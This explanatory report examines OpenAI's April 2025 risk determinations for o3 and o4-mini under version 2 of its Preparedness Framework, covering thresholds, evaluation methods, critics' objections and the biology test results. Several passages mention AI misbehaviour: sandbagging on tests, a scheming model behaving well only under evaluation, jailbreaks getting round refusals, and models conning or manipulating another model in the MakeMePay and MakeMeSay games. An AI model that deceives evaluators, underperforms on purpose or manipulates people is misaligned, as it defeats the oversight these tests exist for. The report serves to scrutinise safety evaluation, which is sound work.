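# OpenAI's risk determinations for o3 and o4-mini under the April 2025 Preparedness Framework

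## What did OpenAI decide about o3 and o4-mini in April 2025?

o3 and o4-mini are two AI models that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released on 16 April 2025. On the same day OpenAI (2025) published the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, a 33-page account of the models' safety tests, and announced in it a decision about how dangerous they were. The company's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal panel that reviews test results, had determined that neither model reached the "High" threshold in any of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means the ability to speed up AI research.

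The decision applied OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own policy for measuring dangerous capabilities and deciding which safeguards they call for. OpenAI had replaced the policy with version 2 one day earlier, and o3 and o4-mini were the first models to launch under it. The three areas are version 2's Tracked Categories, which OpenAI must measure for every release the policy covers. *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a "High" capability as one that significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A model could therefore be of some use to a criminal and still be well below the "High" threshold.

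Because both models fell below High, OpenAI could release them without the safeguards that the framework requires at that level. It also did not have to produce a Safeguards Report, the internal document that explains how the company will contain the risks of a High model.

OpenAI put some protections in place anyway, including a monitor that can block answers related to biological and chemical weapons. The system card attributes the determination to the SAG, while the launch post, *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (OpenAI, 2025), presents the same determination as OpenAI's own. Under the framework, the SAG makes recommendations and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, but neither document describes a separate decision by the leadership.

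### The two models

o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. In it they can try one approach, find an error and try another. OpenAI trained them to do this by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at problems and the training strengthens whatever led to the attempts that scored well. With o3, OpenAI put about ten times more computing power than before into both this training and the model's thinking time in use, and reported that performance was still rising.

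o3 was the more powerful of the two. o4-mini, despite the higher number, is a smaller model that OpenAI built to be fast and cheap; it succeeded o3-mini, while o3 succeeded o1. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI debuts new ‘reasoning’ models and coding agent*, reported that OpenAI called the pair its most capable models yet.

o3 and o4-mini differed from earlier reasoning models in their use of tools. They could search the web, run Python programs, read files, and crop or rotate an image while working on it. OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to teach the models how and when to use tools. In an example from the launch post, a user asks how California's summer energy use will compare with last year's. The model can look up utility data, write a forecasting program, draw a graph and explain the result in one answer. With a Python interpreter, o4-mini solved 99.5% of the problems on the 2025 AIME,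 an American mathematics competition, and o3 solved 98.4%. OpenAI warned against comparing these scores with those of models without tools.

Tools also matter for the risk assessment, because a model that can run commands and read the results can carry out steps that a plain chatbot could only describe.

ChatGPT Plus, Pro and Team subscribers got o3 and o4-mini on the day of release, and business and university customers were to get them a week later. Free users could try o4-mini. Developers could build on both models immediately, though some had to verify their organisations first. OpenAI has since withdrawn both models from ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, its newer model Astra was the first to meet the framework's higher "Critical" threshold, in cybersecurity.

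### Why test before release?

A model that can find mistakes in a laboratory protocol helps vaccine researchers, but it may also help someone trying to grow a pathogen. Companies test for abilities like this because they cannot infer them from how they trained the model. "We really need to have science," Aleksander Madry, then OpenAI's head of preparedness, said in Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023).

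A developer can defend releasing a model by arguing either that it cannot do the dangerous thing or that it can, but safeguards will stop people from getting that help. In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI acknowledged that it had so far relied on the first argument. Its determinations for o3 and o4-mini do the same, so their reliability depends on how well the tests measured what the models could do. If the tests missed a dangerous ability, OpenAI released a High-capability model without the safeguards that its own rules require.

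Outsiders see those tests mainly through the system card. OpenAI's staff also compile the results into an internal Capabilities Report for the SAG. The framework commits OpenAI to publishing the scope of its testing, the evaluations for each Tracked Category and its reasons for deciding to release a model, though it may redact information to protect safety or intellectual property. OpenAI promised in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) to keep publishing such findings with each frontier release. System cards also cover other results, such as how often a model invents facts or refuses harmless requests, but these were not part of the April determination.

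### How the tests work

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as it changes during training. The version proposed for release is the launch candidate. A finding about one checkpoint may not hold for the next. In its system card for o3-mini, OpenAI (2025) described giving a near-final checkpoint to red-teamers, people who try to provoke unsafe behaviour. It then made small improvements before launch and judged that the red-teamers' findings still applied. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI ran automated tests throughout training and on intermediate checkpoints, then ran a final round on the launch candidates. Outside evaluators received both early checkpoints and launch candidates, but whether they had enough time with them is disputed.

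Launch candidates are hard to test because OpenAI has trained them to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered. On one set of questions about biological weapons, the launch candidates consistently refused every step of operational planning, so OpenAI had no answers to grade. OpenAI therefore also tests helpful-only models, which are internal variants trained to answer even unsafe requests. These models gave answers to the same questions that OpenAI could score. Their results are a better guide to what a determined person might extract after getting around the refusals.

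A scaffold is software that lets a model act by running its commands on a computer and returning the output, repeating until the task ends. A capable model with a poor scaffold can fail for trivial reasons, such as being unable to open a file. For its hacking tests, OpenAI used a program that ran whatever commands the models issued on Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with common attack tools.

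Elicitation means trying to bring out the most a model can do, whether through better prompts, better scaffolds or extra training. Technical settings can also affect scores. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair real software faults, OpenAI let the models work with up to 256,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. This raised o4-mini's success rate by about 3% and o3's by less than 1%.

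OpenAI called its results a lower bound on what the models could do, because no one can try every prompt and scaffold. This caveat matters more for a verdict of "below High" than it would for a verdict of "High". A high score on a sound test shows that a model has the ability, but a model that scored low might have done better with a better scaffold or longer runs.

Web browsing can inflate a score, because a model may find the test's answers online without having the skill the test is meant to measure. Researchers call this contamination. Where it was a concern, OpenAI reported only the results of models without web access.

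The scores themselves come in two main forms. Pass@1 is the chance that a model solves a task in a single attempt. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a task one time in ten has a pass@1 of 10%, but its pass@12 is 1 − 0.9^12, or about 72%. A model with a pass@12 of 72% is therefore much weaker than one with a pass@1 of 72%.

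The right measure depends on the task. An intruder who fails to break into a computer can often try again, and one success may be enough. For its hacking challenges, OpenAI ran each model 16 times per challenge and reported pass@12. For SWE-bench Verified it used pass@1 because the model, like a working engineer, has to submit a fix without seeing the tests used to grade it. OpenAI averaged that score over four tries at each of 477 tasks.

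OpenAI also calculated 95% confidence intervals for its pass@1 scores using a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the recorded attempts at each problem and measures how much the overall score varies. This accounts for chance differences between attempts, but not for chance in which problems were included in the test. The method is also unreliable at the extremes. If a model failed a problem on all four tries, every resample also contains four failures, so the chance of success is calculated as zero. OpenAI warned that its intervals could therefore be too narrow, especially on very small tests, such as one of its tests of AI research skill, which has only 18 problems.

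### From the first framework to the release

OpenAI had been rating its models for more than a year before April 2025. The main dates are these:

- 18 December 2023: OpenAI publishes version 1 of its policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), and creates the SAG. Version 1 has four risk levels, from low to critical, and allows the release only of models that score medium or below after safeguards.
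- 20 December 2024: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announces a preview of o3, according to TechTarget.
- 31 January 2025: OpenAI publishes the system card for o3-mini. The rating is medium overall and low in cybersecurity.
- 2 February 2025: OpenAI launches deep research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web and writes reports, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT can now perform comprehensive research for its users* (2025) records.
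- 25 February 2025: The system card for deep research follows. The SAG rates the model medium in all four risk areas of version 1, and it is OpenAI's first model to reach medium in cybersecurity.
- 15 April 2025: Version 2 of the framework replaces version 1.
- 16 April 2025: OpenAI releases o3 and o4-mini and publishes their system card.

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) states that deep research ran on an early version of o3 adapted for web browsing. The SAG had therefore judged a close relative of o3 seven weeks before the April release. OpenAI stated that it completed its Preparedness evaluations before the first paying users got deep research, but it published the evidence about three weeks after they did. It published the evidence for o3 and o4-mini when it released the models.

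The SAG's two determinations are hard to compare directly because OpenAI changed its Preparedness Framework between them. Version 2 has no "medium" level, so a model that OpenAI would have rated medium in February would, by mid-April, have been classified only as below High.

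## What did the new framework require, and how did it differ from the old one?

Under version 2, OpenAI may not release a model that reaches the High threshold in a Tracked Category until it has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs such safeguards during development. The safeguards required for o3 and o4-mini therefore depended on where OpenAI had set the High threshold and who decided whether a model had reached it.

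### How OpenAI chose the three categories

OpenAI deliberately set a high threshold for severe harm and left smaller harms to its other safety work. If a model helped a gang empty a few hundred bank accounts, OpenAI would handle that under its usage policies rather than the framework.

A capability becomes a Tracked Category if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: OpenAI can trace a path from the capability to a severe harm.
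2. Measurable: OpenAI has, or can build, tests whose results closely follow the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could reach the framework's bar of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. Net new: the same kind of attacker could not cause the harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools that existed in about 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could put it right.

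The second criterion, measurability, excludes a capability from the Tracked Categories if nobody knows how to measure it, even if it could kill thousands of people. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) object in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that a capability can do severe harm without being measurable, net new or instantaneous.

OpenAI put some of these cases into its Research Categories: long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. It promised to develop tests and threat models for them but set no High or Critical thresholds, so a worrying result does not by itself delay a release. If a model is sandbagging, for example, the listed response is to find a test method that overcomes this, or else to use a cautious upper estimate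 of the model's ability.

### The thresholds and what follows from them

| Category | Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | High | Give people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered | Meet the High standard for security; put safeguards against misuse in place before external release |
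| Biological and chemical | Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, when connected to laboratory equipment, make a regulated or new biological threat with no human involved | Halt development until it has specified Critical-level safeguards and security; support pandemic preparedness and better public policy |
| Cybersecurity | High | Remove the bottlenecks that limit large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of valuable software flaws | Meet the High standard for security; add misuse safeguards for external release and misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use; support better cyberdefence |
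| Cybersecurity | Critical | Find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them, with no human involved, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Halt development until it has specified Critical-level safeguards and security |
| AI self-improvement | High | Help OpenAI as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer assigned to each of its researchers would have done in 2024 | Meet the High standard for security |
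| AI self-improvement | Critical | Automate AI research fully, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by several months of progress at five times the speed of 2024 | Halt development until it has specified Critical-level safeguards and security |

The security controls protect a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) from thieves and from careless or hostile insiders. Safeguards against misuse include refusals that are hard to bypass, monitoring of users, and limits on access. Misalignment safeguards address harm that a model causes without anyone asking it to.

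A High rating for o3 or o4-mini would not have had the same consequences in all three categories. If the SAG had rated o3 High in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI would have needed safeguards against misuse before releasing it. For a High rating in self-improvement, the only specific requirement is better security. The framework's general rule about minimising risk before release still applies, but OpenAI did not say what that would involve for self-improvement.

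Two of the High thresholds use a fixed baseline year. For biology, OpenAI compares the help a model provides with that of tools available in 2021, so small gains add up across models and a new model can cross the threshold while barely improving on its predecessor. The baseline for self-improvement is 2024. OpenAI also prioritizes biological tests over chemical ones because it regards biological weapons as potentially more severe, and it uses the biological results as an indicator for the whole biological and chemical category.

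The wording leaves a lot to judgement. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the biological threshold does not specify whether a model must enable one novice in ten thousand or all of them. It also warns that, in cybersecurity, a model could make human hackers far more effective well before it automates their work. The phrase "including by" in OpenAI's definition allows the SAG to count such a model as High, but nothing requires it to.

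### Which releases the rules cover

The framework applies to any new or updated release with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report addresses the risk. OpenAI gives four examples. The first is every frontier model it plans to release externally, and it names o3 as one of these. The others are agents that substantially extend what AI can do, even if only OpenAI's own staff use them; important changes in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers train it further; and updates or distilled models with unexpectedly large gains.

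OpenAI can distil a model (train a smaller one on its outputs), fine-tune it (train it further on new examples) or compress it. If OpenAI has found the original model to be below High, the new version ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe that its capability has risen significantly. The SAG settles doubtful cases. This rule saves OpenAI from repeating expensive tests on near-copies, but if the April verdict on o3 was wrong, it would also be wrong for many of the models made from o3. OpenAI later relied on the rule for other releases.

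In Version 1, OpenAI (2023) promised to test models continually, including whenever their effective computing power, a measure that also counts better algorithms, more than doubled. Version 2 has no such threshold. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, saw a loophole in the word "frontier". She told Goldman and Kahn (2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*) that AI companies had used technical definitions of the term as an excuse not to publish safety evaluations for powerful new models. OpenAI had just released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

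### From test results to a decision

Testing starts with the Scalable Evaluations, automated tests that every covered model must go through before release. OpenAI said it relies on automated tests because advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and testing had to keep pace. The tests are meant to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model, so OpenAI commits to running them on a version that hardly ever refuses, with the highest settings and the best available scaffolds.

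Each of these tests has an indicative threshold, a score that OpenAI fixes in advance as a sign that the model may have become High or Critical. The Capabilities Report gives the SAG these scores, together with anything that affects how to read them. The SAG can then decide in one of three ways:

- The model has crossed a threshold, and OpenAI should put the matching safeguards in place and assess them.
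- The model has not crossed a threshold, and OpenAI need do nothing more.
- The evidence is not good enough, and OpenAI should carry out a deep dive, such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study.

The SAG considers the indicative thresholds in this decision but is not bound by them. If every score falls short of its threshold, the SAG may conclude that the model is below High. If a score passes, the SAG still weighs the other evidence, including how sound the test was. This discretion is reasonable because a model can do well on a poor test without having the dangerous skill. But it also means that an outsider cannot check a verdict just by comparing a score with a threshold. The framework lists no indicative thresholds, and OpenAI did not explicitly promise to publish them.

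The SAG then sends its recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive chooses. The leadership appoints the SAG's members and chair, and can reject the SAG's advice or decide without the SAG. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and can require reports about them, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

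Coggins and colleagues conclude from this arrangement that the framework guarantees no protective measures. They used affordance analysis, a method for assessing which actions an object makes possible and how strongly it pushes people towards them, on a scale from allowing an action to demanding it. In their reading, OpenAI's policy requests some safety measures but demands none. This result follows partly from their method. They stress that the framework is, materially, a PDF file, and they count something as a demand only if no one can get around it, a standard that no voluntary company policy would meet.

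Their specific points are stronger. The chief executive, Sam Altman, chooses the SAG's members, controls the resources for testing, and can overrule or bypass the group, so its independence depends on the person it is supposed to advise. The board is the only check above him, and Coggins and colleagues note that OpenAI's board failed when it tried to hold him to account in 2023. They also describe Altman as a co-leader of the board's safety committee, but their source is OpenAI's 2024 announcement of the committee's formation, which doesn't show who led it in April 2025.

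Version 2 kept this structure from version 1, under which the leadership made the final decisions, could act without the SAG, and answered to a board that could reverse its decisions. Version 2 dropped the requirement that the leadership consult the board when appointing the SAG, and the provision that the board would receive documents without having to ask for them.

### What version 1 required

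The old framework applied its four risk levels to four categories. OpenAI rated each model twice, once without its safety measures (before mitigation) and once with them (after mitigation). It could release a model only if the second rating was Medium or below, and continue developing it only if that rating was High or below. The table shows what Medium and High meant, how the SAG rated o3-mini in January 2025, and what became of each category.

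| Version 1 category | Medium | High | o3-mini | In version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Makes skilled attackers much more productive, for example by more than doubling their speed on key tasks | Develops valuable attacks on well-defended targets by itself, or carries out such an operation from a detailed plan | Low | Tracked |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Helps experts to create a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a new threat, or anyone with basic training to create a threat | Medium | Biology and chemistry tracked; nuclear and radiological moved to research |
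| Persuasion | Is about as persuasive as typical human writing | Is as persuasive as a person who can shift opinion across a whole country | Medium | Removed |
| Model autonomy | Completes varied chains of actions and acquires resources, or does well-specified coding tasks | Does open-ended research tasks in a working AI codebase that would be a significant step towards self-improvement | Medium | Self-improvement tracked; long-range autonomy and replication moved to research |

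OpenAI found that o3-mini could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but could not replace the hands-on laboratory skill that a novice would lack. It was also the first OpenAI model to reach Medium in autonomy, mainly because it could repair real software. With OpenAI's internal tools, it solved 61% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. On a harder test, in which models had to reproduce code changes made by OpenAI's own engineers, o3-mini scored 0%. OpenAI suspected that poor instruction-following caused this score, because the model kept calling a nonexistent tool even after repeated correction. The score is therefore weak evidence that the model lacked the underlying skill.

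For the second rating, OpenAI planned to repeat the same dangerous-capability tests after adding its safety measures. This method had a serious flaw, because a model that had learned to refuse would appear less dangerous even though users can often get round refusals with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat them. In version 2, OpenAI called the approach flawed and dropped it. It now measures capability without letting refusals affect the results, and assesses each safeguard separately. This is probably the clearest improvement in the rewrite, and even *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, which criticizes much of the document, welcomes it.

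### Would the old rules have blocked o3?

The old framework probably wouldn't have blocked the release of o3 and o4-mini. It allowed release at a Medium rating, and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) had already rated deep research, which is closely related to o3, Medium in every category. The old rule also depended on the rating after mitigation. Even if o3 had been rated High without its safety training, the launch version's refusals could have lowered its post-mitigation rating to Medium.

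A finding of "below High" in April is not quite the same as "Medium or below" under the old rules, because OpenAI also rewrote the definitions. The most important difference is in biology. Under version 1, a model was High if it enabled an expert to develop a new threat of any kind. Under version 2, helping experts counts only at the Critical level, and only if the new threat is highly dangerous. A model that helped experts design a new but weaker weapon would have been High before the change and could be below High after it. OpenAI had listed a test for this danger among its tests for o3-mini, a campaign in which experts probed whether models gave real help in designing new chemical and biological threats.

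The cybersecurity threshold seems slightly lower in version 2. Version 1 covered high-value attacks on hardened targets, while version 2 covers "reasonably hardened" targets and any vulnerability of operational use. A model that is truly below the new threshold would probably have been below the old one too. The two autonomy thresholds are harder to compare, because the old one described a task that the model could do and the new one describes the total benefit to OpenAI's researchers.

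To be rated High in the remaining category, persuasion, under version 1, o3 would have needed to be as persuasive as someone who can change opinion across a whole country. The models just before it showed no sign of that. But version 2 did not require OpenAI to test o3 for persuasion, so there isn't enough evidence to say firmly whether it would have been rated High.

### Which tests were no longer required

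The largest group of tests that OpenAI dropped measured persuasion. The o3-mini system card reports four of them. In one, OpenAI took posts from ChangeMyView, an internet forum where people invite others to change their minds, and had models write replies. Human judges scored the models' arguments and those of real forum users from 1 to 5, giving 3,000 ratings in all. A reply from o3-mini, o1 or GPT-4o had roughly an 80 to 90% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen human reply. OpenAI considered results well above the 95th percentile clearly superhuman, but did not observe any.

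In a second test, people compared short political messages from different models. The other two tests set models against each other. In MakeMePay, one model played a con artist and tried to get money out of GPT-4o, which had been given an imaginary $100. A version of o3-mini without safety training obtained a payment in 79% of conversations, though it collected only 9% of the money available. In MakeMeSay, the same version tricked GPT-4o into saying a secret word 73% of the time. These games differ greatly from an election campaign, but they let OpenAI see whether newer models were better at manipulation than earlier ones.

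OpenAI also dropped three tests on nuclear and radiological weapons. In the most demanding, ten specialists held 123 conversations with a version of o3-mini that did not refuse requests, and graded the risk of each. They initially rated 61 conversations Low, 54 Medium and eight High, but further expert reviews lowered all eight High ratings. The other two were multiple-choice tests, with 222 and 87 questions. OpenAI acknowledged that its lack of access to classified information limited what it could conclude, and gave this as a reason for making nuclear weapons a Research Category.

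OpenAI had also tested models on tasks that an AI system might need to sustain itself, such as setting up a server or creating a Bitcoin wallet. These tests fell under autonomous replication, which is now also a Research Category.

Version 2 does not forbid any of this work, and OpenAI still tests for many risks outside the framework. Coggins and colleagues list 13 such areas from the system card for o3 and o4-mini, including hallucinations, bias, deception and scheming. Their list does not include persuasion or nuclear weapons. They also calculate that the framework gives low priority to 21 of the 24 AI risk categories in an MIT catalogue. But the catalogue includes matters that OpenAI never meant this framework to cover, such as unequal performance across social groups, so the figure is a weaker criticism than it may seem.

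### Was it right to remove persuasion?

OpenAI said it removed persuasion from the framework because many problems of AI persuasion need solutions from society as a whole, and because persuasion did not fit the framework's criteria, including its definition of severe harm. It would instead rely on the Model Spec, its published guide to how its models should behave, along with limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

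Critics thought this underestimated the danger. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman and Kahn that it was a mistake at a time when language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutes, argued that persuasion could be an existential danger for children or for people living under authoritarian governments. Bogen said it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their models came close to posing them.

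An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who asked Goldman and Kahn not to name him, defended the decision, saying that persuasion is hard to measure before release and a vaguer danger than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also supports the removal but expresses some concern about manipulation and deception.

Both defences are reasonable for the persuasion OpenAI was measuring, which was mostly argument and small-scale trickery, but they fit the extreme case less well. In version 1, a model reached Critical if it could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest, which OpenAI described as a powerful weapon for controlling nations. Harm on that scale would surely be severe, and OpenAI didn't explain which of its five criteria such a model would fail. The most likely is the last, that the harm be instantaneous or irremediable, because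 public opinion seldom changes instantly. But a population that has already been manipulated may not see anything to put right, so the harm could be irremediable.

### Did "low" and "medium" do any work?

OpenAI said it dropped the two lower levels because they "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". That is true of decisions to release a model, since both levels allowed release. It fits less well with the o3-mini system card, in which OpenAI reported that it had strengthened its safety measures and increased monitoring for weapons-related and persuasive misuse, partly because of the Medium ratings.

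The old levels also gave early warning of rising risk. In the system cards, the cybersecurity rating rose from Low for o3-mini to Medium for deep research within a month. Version 2 has no label to distinguish a model far below High from one just short of it.

Version 1 already allowed OpenAI to release models rated Medium, and OpenAI had released o1 with Medium ratings for persuasion and for biology and chemistry. Coggins and colleagues therefore overstate the change when they argue that, by dropping the "medium" level, OpenAI encourages the release of models with a Medium capability for severe harm.

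*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* separately recommends a safety buffer, which would replace some of what was lost. Test results give only a lower bound on a model's capabilities, but a decision to release it needs an upper bound. Testers would therefore estimate how much better the model might do with improved prompts, tools or tests, and add that margin to its result before comparing it with a threshold. In Version 2, OpenAI promises to take the uncertainty into account but does not include a margin.

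### The clause on rivals

Version 2 also adds a section on what OpenAI may do if another company releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release would raise the risk for everyone and limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. It could then lower its requirements in the same risk area, but only after rigorously confirming what had happened and judging that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger.

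Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that the clause foreshadowed a race to the bottom and showed that competition, not safety, governed the company's decisions. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues in the clause's favor that a public exception with conditions is better than a quiet one, but doubts that OpenAI would keep its safeguards above a rival's. OpenAI would judge for itself whether most of the conditions had been met, and the framework does not require an outsider to confirm that judgment.

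The clause allows OpenAI to adjust the level of its safeguards, but not to do without them. Goldman and Kahn described it more broadly, as letting OpenAI consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. They also contrasted the new policy with an earlier promise never to release anything above "medium risk", but that promise applied to risk after mitigation. Under either version, OpenAI could have released a model that was High before mitigation if it had made the model safe enough. The clause did not affect o3 and o4-mini, because neither needed High-level safeguards that OpenAI could have relaxed.

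### What happens at Critical?

For each category, the framework's first requirement at the Critical level was to halt development until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards and security. OpenAI did not describe what would be adequate because, it said, it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one.

The halt is stricter in one respect than version 1, which let development continue if mitigation lowered the risk to High. But OpenAI writes the missing standard itself, and may have to do so while a valuable model is on hold. This situation became real when Astra received a Critical rating in cybersecurity.

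Some requirements at the High level are also loose. Version 2 includes far more protections than version 1 against models that might cause harm on their own, which *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls a real improvement, but only a High rating in cybersecurity clearly triggers them. The commentary also objects that OpenAI would accept good behaviour in tests as evidence that a model is safe, because a scheming model could behave well in tests and cause harm only rarely after release.

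### Outside checks and fine-tuned models

In version 1, OpenAI promised that qualified, independent auditors would check its evaluations by reproducing the results or reviewing the methods. Under version 2, outsiders test a model's dangerous capabilities if OpenAI decides that a release warrants it and if testing is "available and feasible". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the new wording weaker but more honest, arguing that OpenAI had ignored the old commitment. Version 2 also dropped the yearly safety drills because OpenAI preferred to put its effort into continuous red-teaming.

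Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that the new framework also lacked version 1's commitment to test versions of each model fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse. For biology, that would mean training the model further on the skills a weapon-maker needs, then testing how much it could do. A helpful-only model is a weaker substitute because it hasn't been trained for the dangerous task.

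In version 2, OpenAI ties its testing effort to the access that users will have, and gives fine-tuning as an example of what to do if it plans to release a model's weights. Adler wrote on X that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He said he was glad to see the framework updated and, as Euronews reported in *OpenAI says it could ‘adjust’ AI model safeguards* (2025), he thought it better to remove a commitment than to keep it without following it. But he wanted OpenAI to be open about the reduction. The framework's list of changes mentions a more detailed approach to eliciting capabilities but omits the removal of the promise to test fine-tuned versions.

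OpenAI may never have fully kept that promise. In an earlier post, *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, Adler praised OpenAI as the only company to have made the commitment but found little public evidence that it was following through. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had run such tests only on older, less capable models. The o3-mini system card is consistent with that report. Its results for biological laboratory tasks on a computer include a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, but not of o1 or o3-mini. The fine-tuned GPT-4o completed one of three tasks in 10% of attempts and never completed the other two.

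OpenAI did not explain the narrower rule, but the framework implies a reason. Someone using o3 through ChatGPT cannot retrain it, so testing a retrained o3 would measure a danger that the release does not create. If OpenAI later let customers fine-tune the model in ways that made its earlier report outdated, the coverage rule would require a new assessment.

The argument is weaker if o3's weights are stolen, because the thief could fine-tune them at will. OpenAI requires its High standard of security only for models it has already judged to be High. A model could therefore be below High in tests without fine-tuning, receive less protection as a result, and become more dangerous once a thief fine-tuned it.

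## Why were the models judged below High in biology and chemistry?

To be rated High in this category, a model must give a "novice" meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. By "novice", OpenAI means someone with a basic technical background in a relevant field, who is closer to a biology student than to a random member of the public. OpenAI fears that terrorists would attack more often, using known agents.

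The threshold for High concerns how much a model would increase a novice's probability of success compared with using only the tools of 2021. OpenAI did not state how large an increase would be meaningful, and its system card reports no trial in which novices used o3 or o4-mini. OpenAI instead tested the models on their own with four sets of questions and compared most of the scores with human scores.

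OpenAI concluded from the results that both models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It considered this risk limited because such experts already know a great deal, but said the ability might be an early sign of what later models could do.

### What did the four tests find?

| Test | Format | Human scores | Results for o3 and o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | Written answers on five stages of creating a biological threat | None reported | Helpful-only versions above 20% at every stage; launch candidates refused all operational planning |
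| Virology troubleshooting | 350 multiple-choice questions, using text and images | Average 40% | All versions above 40% |
| ProtocolQA | 108 questions with short written answers | 19 PhD scientists: median 42%, consensus 54% | All versions below 54%; all but one below 42% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Multiple-choice questions | PhD experts: 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% | Above 63%, but none above 80% |

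OpenAI wrote the long-form questions with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work. An older OpenAI model, o1-preview, graded the answers against detailed rubrics, and OpenAI checked its grading against a biosecurity expert's. The helpful-only models seemed able to combine information on all five stages, from the first idea to the release of an agent. OpenAI therefore described the test as close to saturation, the point where its scores no longer distinguish between strong models.

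This result points towards a High rating, but it is hard to interpret. OpenAI reported no human score for comparison. It also described the models' scores only as above 20%, without explaining how that fits with the test being nearly saturated.

The virology questions were unpublished and came from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Every model beat the human average, but so did the much weaker GPT-4o, so beating that average means little by itself. The margin over GPT-4o is more informative. In its February system card for deep research, which is closely related to o3, OpenAI reported that a version of deep research without safety measures had scored 62%, 21 percentage points more than GPT-4o.

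ProtocolQA gave the clearest evidence against a High rating. OpenAI adapted it from a multiple-choice test published by FutureHouse, a research organisation, and made it harder by requiring written answers. Each question presents a common laboratory protocol containing a serious mistake, describes the result of following it, and asks how to fix the protocol. The human scores came from scientists who each had more than a year of laboratory experience. Every version of o3 and o4-mini scored below the scientists' consensus, and only the helpful-only o3 with web access scored at or above their median.

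That exception matters because it is the version closest to what the framework asks OpenAI to test. The best score in February was 28%, so the top result rose by at least 14 points in seven weeks. Some of the rise may come from online discussion of the published questions, a risk OpenAI acknowledged, but that cannot explain why the other versions did poorly.

The test of tacit knowledge covers what people usually learn from colleagues or by trying a protocol themselves. Gryphon Scientific helped write the test, which is unpublished. Web access raised the score of o3's launch candidate by 7 points but did not raise o4-mini's.

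The tacit-knowledge scores are mixed evidence. A novice using o3 would have an adviser that outscored about four in five PhD experts, but the test was multiple-choice, so the model only had to recognise the right answer. No version beat the experts' consensus score. OpenAI did not define "consensus", but such scores usually come from pooling several people's answers, which makes them hard to beat. Few would-be attackers could consult a panel of experts, so a model might be very useful to them even if it scored below the consensus.

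### What did the tests leave out?

None of the four tests covers chemical weapons. OpenAI's policy is to use biological results as an indicator for the whole category, so the published evidence for the chemical half of the verdict is entirely indirect. Two government bodies, the US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute, also had early access to test the models' biological abilities, and the UK institute tested chemistry as well. OpenAI's card does not report what they found.

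The four tests for o3 and o4-mini also omit the use of tools to carry out tasks, which was these models' main advance. As an example of its methods, the framework describes testing how useful a model's information would be to someone creating a biological weapon, and how well the model can work with relevant tools, such as those for ordering materials online. The four tests mostly cover the information. Some included web access, but only for finding answers.

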